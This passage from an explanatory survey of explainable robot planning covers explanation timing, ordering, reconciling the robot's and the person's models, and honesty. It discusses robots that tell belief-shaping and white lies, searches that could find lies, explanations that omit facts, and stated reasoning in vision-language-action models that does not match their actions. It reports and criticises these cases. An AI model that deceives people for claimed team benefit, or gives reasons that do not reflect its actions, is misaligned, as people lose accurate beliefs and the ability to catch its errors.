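When an explanation has several parts, the robot can give each part just before the person needs it. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) call this online explanation in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*. In their example, a voice assistant's user has an early meeting, a lunchtime presentation, a broken car and no coffee beans. The assistant mentions the lack of beans when it suggests instant coffee, and the broken car when it is time to call a taxi.

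Fetch would first pick up the block, as the person expects. Before its second action, it would say that moving requires a tucked arm. The person's expected plan would then match the rest of Fetch's plan, so Fetch would not need to explain anything else.

Zakershahrak and colleagues tried three rules for when the robot has to say something:

- *Everything so far:* the person's expected plan must match the robot's from the first action up to the present one.
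- *Next action:* only the coming action has to match, on the assumption that a busy person won't think back.
- *Any optimal plan:* the robot's actions so far must match the beginning of at least one of the person's optimal plans.

The third rule avoids needless explanations when two corridors are equally long. To apply it, the robot compares the cost of the best plan in the person's model with the cost of the best plan that begins with the robot's own actions. If the costs are equal, the robot can stay silent.

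A later correction can make an earlier action look wrong again, which is the problem that monotonic explanations solve. A search that starts from the robot's model can rule this out but is slow. Zakershahrak and colleagues use a faster search that sometimes has to backtrack, so under the first rule the robot must prepare all the parts before it starts.

To test this, researchers had people supervise a simulated rover while solving spatial puzzles. The introduction given to participants left out several facts about the rover, such as its limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable, including two random actions that the researchers had inserted.

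| When the rover explained | Judgements that were right | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| In parts, at arbitrary times | 75% | 8.8 |
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| Online, everything so far | 86% | 5.3 |
| Online, next action | 85% | 5.3 |
| Online, any optimal plan | 87% | 4.9 |

The online versions were significantly better than the other two ($p < 0.001$), and participants also reported a lower workload. Splitting the explanation without regard to timing (first row) did worse than giving it all at once ($p = 0.043$ for accuracy), so the benefit must come from when people hear each part. For example, a fact about the camera doesn't help someone who has already had to judge what the camera did.

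The researchers recruited 150 people but excluded the 56 who didn't catch both inserted actions, so the results describe fairly attentive supervisors. Online explanation also doesn't suit someone who has to approve the plan before it begins, because they need all the reasons first.

### Putting corrections in an order that is easy to follow

The example of Amy, who keeps planning a shopping trip until she hears that the shops are closed, comes from Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*. They measure the effort of each correction by how much it changes the person's plan, for instance its cost. Shopping costs Amy 5, or 1 if the car is ready and the weather is good. The park costs 10, or 9 under the same conditions. If the lower prices require both conditions, the two orders compare as follows:

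| Order | Cost of Amy's best plan | Total change | Total of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, weather, holiday | 5 → 5 → 1 → 9 | 12 | 80 |
| Holiday, car, weather | 5 → 10 → 10 → 9 | 6 | 26 |

The first order makes shopping look most attractive just before Amy has to give it up. Squaring the changes penalises such jumps. Zhang and Zakershahrak also propose counting how many actions in the plan change, and leave tests with people to future work.

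In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak and colleagues learned the measure from people instead. Participants told someone trapped in a damaged office building which doors were blocked and what else had changed. After training on 66 explanations, the program predicted the order people chose in 23 of 27 new ones.

The follow-up test used an escape room. New participants heard about the dangerous passages one at a time and had four minutes to find the best safe route.

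| Order of the warnings | Found the right route | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 42 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52 |
| Nearest to the start first | 8 of 12 | 58 |

The difference in workload was significant. The evidence that the learned order improves performance is weaker, since Fisher's exact test on these counts gives $p = 0.25$ against the random order and $p = 0.02$ against the nearest-first order. The nearest-first order, which may seem sensible to a designer, did worst, though only 12 people received it.

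### Saying the most informative thing first

Sometimes the person doesn't have a wrong expectation so much as no idea what the robot is doing. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, have the robot choose the statement $o$ that brings the person's model closest to its own. If $\pi_R$ is the robot's plan and $b_R$ its beliefs and goal, this is the statement that maximises

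$$\log P_h(\pi_R, b_R \mid o),$$

where $P_h$ is the robot's estimate of what the person considers likely. Suppose four goals seem equally likely, and every plan starts in the central corridor. Hearing "I will navigate to the central corridor" leaves the robot's true goal at 25%. If only two of the plans involve a red circle, "I will grab a red circle" raises it to 50%.

In the study, ten people saw pictures of a warehouse in which a robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. They read the robot's planned actions one at a time, and after each one they chose one of three possible goals or said they didn't know. When the robot gave its most informative actions first, 85% of their predictions were right after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. When it started with its last action and worked backwards, people needed half the plan to do as well. When it described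 its actions in the order it would perform them, they needed nearly the whole plan. The informative order was significantly better than both ($p = 0.04$ and $p = 0.0014$).

This result is useful despite the small sample, because most systems describe actions in order. However, the most informative actions were usually those that directly achieved the goal, such as picking up an object, so a robot that only stated its goal might do just as well. The method also assumes that the person already knows how the robot's actions work. They learn only what the robot will do, so someone who believes there is a cold can in the refrigerator would find out that the robot is going to the pantry but not why.

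The best order therefore depends on what the person doesn't understand. Someone who doesn't know the goal should probably hear that first, even if the robot won't reach it for some time. If someone knows the goal but is wrong about the camera or the arm, the explanation can wait until just before the step that would puzzle them. None of these experiments included both kinds of person, so a robot that meets a stranger would still have to find out which kind they are.

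## What if the robot is wrong or its explanation is untrue?

Model reconciliation moves the person's model towards the robot's, which only helps if the robot's model is right. Zhang and Zakershahrak explicitly assume that it is, and say that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have corrected it. They add that an explanation may reveal such an error and lead to an error report, but their method has no step in which the robot then revises its model.

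### A complete explanation of a mistake

Suppose there is a cold can in the refrigerator, but the robot's camera missed it behind a carton of milk. According to $M^R$ the refrigerator has no cold can, so the robot sets off for the pantry. When the person asks why, the search for the smallest correction finds that the two models differ about the can and stops after one edit: "There is no cold can in the refrigerator."

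This explanation passes every formal test, because it agrees with the robot's model and makes the pantry plan optimal in the person's model. But it replaces the person's correct belief with a false one. The search can't detect this because it compares the two models only with each other, not with the actual kitchen.

A sensible person wouldn't simply accept the correction. Suppose the camera overlooks a can 10% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. For someone who was 90% sure of the can,

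$$P(\text{can} \mid \text{robot saw none}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.47.$$

Someone who put the can there this morning and was 99% sure it was there should still be 91% sure. The definition of a complete explanation takes both of them to zero. The robot would do better to say "I looked in the refrigerator and didn't see a can", because the person could then judge how good the evidence is.

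People may trust the robot too much to do this. Sakai and Nagai say people commonly believe that robots do not lie and that what robots know is always correct. They think this is why a robot's explanation can change beliefs that people would otherwise keep. This trust would also make people more likely to adopt the robot's errors.

### Letting the person object

The wheelchair-mounted arm in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* lets its user overwrite the robot's false beliefs about the scene. It accepts these corrections without checking them, so it would also copy the user's mistakes.

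Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a program that lets people accept one part of an explanation and reject another. It helps a fire commander plan how to put out fires in a city. In their example, RADAR's plan includes unexpected steps to alert the fire chief, which it explains are required before the commander deploys either rescuers or big engines. The commander agrees about the rescuers but not the engines, so RADAR changes its model and makes a new plan. This suits an expert whose knowledge of the rules is more accurate than RADAR's model, but a novice could reject a correction they needed.

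In Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, neither side starts with the full picture. Let $\pi^R_h$ be the policy the person expects from the robot and $\pi^H_r$ the policy the robot expects from the person. The two sides exchange explanations to minimise

$$d(\pi^R_h, \pi^R) + d(\pi^H_r, \pi^H),$$

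where $d$ measures how far apart two policies are. A dialogue starts when the person interrupts or when the robot sees them do something it didn't expect. A language model then decides who is missing a fact, and the person restates whatever the robot has told them, to check that they understood it.

A low score means that the robot and the person can predict each other, which they could also do if they shared a mistake. If both become convinced that the refrigerator is empty, both terms could be zero even though the can is still inside. Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which people and a robot organise a dinner party. Everything that either side believes at the start is true, so the experiment would test how well they fill gaps in their knowledge, not how they settle a disagreement about a fact.

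Disagreement is the subject of Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*. Their dialogues have four kinds of move. The person can *query* a claim, the robot can *support* it with an argument, either side can *refute* what the other has said, and either can say that they *understand*. An argument is a minimal, consistent set of statements that implies a claim. In the kitchen, a dialogue might go like this:

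1. The person asks why the robot thinks the refrigerator has no cold can.
2. The robot replies that it looked and saw none, and that it sees whatever is there.
3. The person objects that the milk carton hides the back of the shelf.
4. The robot has no counterargument and says that it understands.

Vasileiou and colleagues want the person to understand the decision from the robot's perspective, even if they disagree with it, so the dialogue changes only the person's knowledge base and the robot still goes to the pantry. They prove that every dialogue ends and achieves this aim. In their worked example, the robot cannot answer the person's last objection, but the update still adds the disputed claim to the person's knowledge base and deletes the rule behind the objection. This is reasonable if the knowledge base represents $M^R_h$, since the robot does believe the claim, but it would be a bad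 way to find out what is in the refrigerator.

In a test of the method, 97 people had to find out why a simulated household robot called Roomie was offline. One group got a single explanation, and the other could keep choosing follow-up questions from a prepared list.

| | Single explanation | Dialogue | Dialogue, one question asked | Dialogue, several questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
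| Comprehension (out of 4) | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

The difference in comprehension is very large, but part of it probably comes from the test. There were four questions with four options each, so guessing would give an average score of 1. The group with a single explanation did much worse than that. The introduction had told everyone that the app showed Roomie as connected and that a flashing light suggested the internet port was in use, and both were among the wrong answers. The dialogue gave people both more information and the chance to argue, and we can't separate the effects of the two. Roomie was also right throughout, so nobody had to correct it.

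*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that a person's objections should change the decision. It criticises current explanation methods for treating the system's reasoning as fixed, and proposes that people supply reasons and constraints from which the system rebuilds its argument. Formal rules can't guarantee a good result by themselves, because their guarantees depend on whether the system has extracted people's arguments accurately and completely (*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, 2026).

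Sakai and Nagai consider it difficult for a robot to revise its own knowledge while it explains, because it has to weigh how reliable the information, the other party and its existing knowledge are. For a fact about the kitchen, it is often easier for the robot to move the milk and look again.

### Three ways to mislead someone with a correct model

In *Truthful AI* (2021), which concerns AI systems that use language, an honest system avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe, while a truthful one mostly avoids stating falsehoods. By these definitions, a robot that fails to see the can and says there isn't one is honest but not truthful. If the robot could have known that its camera often misses things, its statement might also be what the paper calls a negligent falsehood.

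People can also form false beliefs when the robot's model is accurate. Suppose the robot can see the cold can and is saving it for later, but tells the person, "Your brother drank it." This single change makes the pantry plan optimal in the person's model, so they will probably stop asking. They may also buy more drinks or complain to their brother.

The original search can't produce this lie, because each edit has to agree with $M^R$. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a designer could drop this rule and use the same search to find lies. They suggest that telling the truth may be computationally easier, because a lying robot has many more possible models to choose from, but a lie can sometimes take fewer tests to find. For example, if the models differ in 10 statements and the shortest honest explanation needs three of them, the search may have to test 175 sets of edits. If one false edit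 among 50 possible statements is enough for a lie, the search needs at most 50 tests.

A true explanation can mislead by relying on a false belief. Suppose the refrigerator is empty and the cellar is open but has no cold cans. If the person believes the cellar is locked, the robot only has to say that the refrigerator is empty. Otherwise, the person might suggest the cellar, and the robot would also have to say that there are no cold cans there. The explanation is complete, but the person still thinks the cellar is locked and won't look there for anything else. Sreedharan and colleagues say this could be called a lie by omission, though they use "lie" only for statements that the robot knows to be false. The same can happen in Dung and Son's dialogues, which stop once the person accepts the plan.

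In the third case, the explanation accurately describes the wrong policy. Suppose a taxi's neural network sends it to the fuel station after a certain distance, while a readable copy of the network follows the rule "refuel when the tank is nearly empty". In training, the tank was always nearly empty after that distance, so the two agreed in every state, and the copy's high fidelity score would not reveal the difference. If the tank later springs a leak, someone who has read the copy will expect the taxi to refuel, but it will run out of fuel.

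### Should robots be allowed to lie?

Sakai and Nagai see no problem with a robot that solves a hard mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the solution with a figure that the user can follow, since this does the user no particular harm. But they also describe a robot that breaks a cup and buys a new one. Asked why it bought the cup, it says, "because the old cup was dirty", or "because today is your birthday". Sakai and Nagai expect that most people would be furious if they found out the truth.

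In both examples, the robot's explanation differs from its actual reasoning, so that alone can't make the cup story wrong. A more plausible difference is what the person would do with the truth. The figure shows them a valid way to reach the answer, which they can check. The cup story keeps them from learning that the robot breaks things, which they would want to know before letting it carry the glasses. Even the figure could mislead someone who wanted to know how the robot works, say to judge whether it could solve a harder problem.

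A robot can have good reasons to simplify its explanation. A full account of its reasoning would often be useless to the person, and every minimal explanation leaves something out. An explanation in broader terms than the robot used can still be true and easier to apply. Simplifying seems reasonable as long as the simplified statement holds in the robot's model, the person can ask for more detail, and the robot doesn't leave out anything that would change what the person does.

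The case for outright lies rests on the benefit to the team. Sreedharan and colleagues compare it with the long debate over doctors who prescribe placebos or withhold information. They describe two situations in which a robot might lie to a teammate:

- *Belief shaping:* it says something false so that the teammate acts in a way it expects to be better for the team.
- *White lies:* the true explanation takes too long to give or to understand, so it gives a simpler false one.

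Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about such cases in an imagined search-and-rescue mission. In the belief-shaping case, one teammate says that an area is already clear so that the other will search elsewhere. In the white-lie case, rubble in several places has forced one teammate to take a strange route. Instead of listing all the rubble, that teammate falsely says that a door is blocked, which makes the route look sensible. Some participants judged a human who misled a human, others a robot that misled a human, and others a human who misled a robot.

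Opinion on belief shaping split into two camps and differed little between the three groups. People were more receptive to the white lie, especially in the group where the robot was the one being misled, where about 60% viewed it positively. When people heard that the teammate would find out, support for the white lie remained only in that group.

Participants were much happier with a true simplification. Instead of listing the rubble, the teammate could say that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map, even though the teammate hadn't reasoned in those terms. Among participants who judged an explanation between two humans, more than half supported this and only 15% opposed it. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human.

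Sreedharan and colleagues read this work generously when they cite it as evidence that lay users seem open to deception that is guaranteed to help the team. Across all the scenarios, participants tended to be clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate, and the group that accepted it most was judging lies told *to* a robot. Participants judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so, although Chakraborti and Kambhampati had suggested that a robot need not feel bad about lying. The questions also stated the benefit as a fact ("since it achieves greater teaming performance"), and none of the participants had been lied to themselves.

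A real robot can't guarantee that a lie will help. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that the robot may have a faulty sensor, outdated information or a gap in its reasoning, and that people may be far more critical of a robot that lied than of one that made an honest mistake. Lies also make the robot's mistakes harder to correct. If the robot lists the piles of rubble it believes are there, a commander who knows that one has gone can say so. If it falsely says that the door is blocked, she can't see which belief to question, and she may send someone to clear the door. Suppose the lie saves her listening time equivalent to 8 moves, but there is a 10% chance that she wastes 100 moves on the door. The lie then wastes 10 moves on average, which is more than it saves.

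### Do a robot's stated reasons match its actions?

Newer robots often produce what looks like an explanation without being asked. In a reasoning vision-language-action model, one network generates a plan in words and then generates movements. The movements may not match the plan, so reading the plan as the reason for them could mislead people.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket. It writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but its arm grasps the cream cheese. Anyone who asked this robot what it was doing would get a sensible but false answer. In tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

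Their remedy is to generate several possible movements, simulate each one, and have a vision-language model pick the one whose outcome best fits the written plan. This raised the success rate by 8% on familiar tasks and beat earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of tasks. The method should also make the plan a better guide to what the robot will do next, but the robot could still follow the plan for reasons the plan doesn't state.

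In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for self-driving cars. Reasoning is *functional* if it improves the driving and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produces the action. On 200 samples, they compared a driving model with a version that had extra training to reduce the error in its predicted path. The extra training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

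A direct test would change the reasoning and see whether the action follows. If $o$ is the camera image, $z$ the manoeuvre that the model writes down and $a$ its action, strict faithfulness requires

$$P(a \mid do(z = z'), o) = P(a \mid z').$$

When someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right, whatever the image shows. This requirement is stricter than most people need, because a car needs the image to turn safely. A person mainly wants to know whether the stated reason made a difference. If the car's explanation for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree isn't there.

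Such interventions are impractical to use in training, so Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check whether the steps are consistent, from the image through the description, justification and manoeuvre to the path. By their measure, training with this critic improved faithfulness by 4% over one existing method and 18% over another. On artificially altered images of rare situations, the model responded to the changes 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could choose its action in some other way and still give a consistent explanation.

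Language models studied without a robot have also given plausible reasoning that did not reflect their internal computation, according to work that Foutter and colleagues cite. Later work they cite found the same problem in natural settings. If a robot uses such a model, its stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis about its policy that still needs testing.

### Trust without better prediction

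People can come to trust a robot more without getting better at predicting what it will do. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) shows this with expressions instead of explanations. After a robot made errors in construction-style tasks, its facial and audio expressions restored much of the lost trust but only partly restored people's beliefs about its reliability and abilities. After one failure, 90% of people were willing to let it try again, but after two, only 63% were, apparently because the second failure changed their view of the robot despite its expressions.

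More informative messages don't always produce more trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people trusted a robot more after a failed grasp if it showed that it was aware of the failure. Showing partial awareness raised trust about as much as showing full awareness ($p = 0.15$ for the difference). A designer who measured only trust would have little reason to make the robot's account more complete.

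*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or their decisions. Admoni and colleagues saw a similar result with written summaries of simulated agents, even though the summaries were popular. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), whose title states its main finding, studied only language models, using news headlines and trivia. It is unclear how far the result carries over to a robot whose actions people can watch.

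Better decisions don't prove that people understand the robot. Suppose a robot's recommendations are right 80% of the time, and a person decides well by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Accepts right recommendations | Accepts wrong recommendations | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| After an explanation that only raises trust | 90% | 90% | 74% |
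| After an explanation that shows when the robot is wrong | 90% | 40% | 84% |

An explanation that only raises trust still improves the result by 12 points, because the robot is usually right. A study can distinguish this from an explanation that helps people spot errors only if it includes cases where the robot is wrong and reports them separately.
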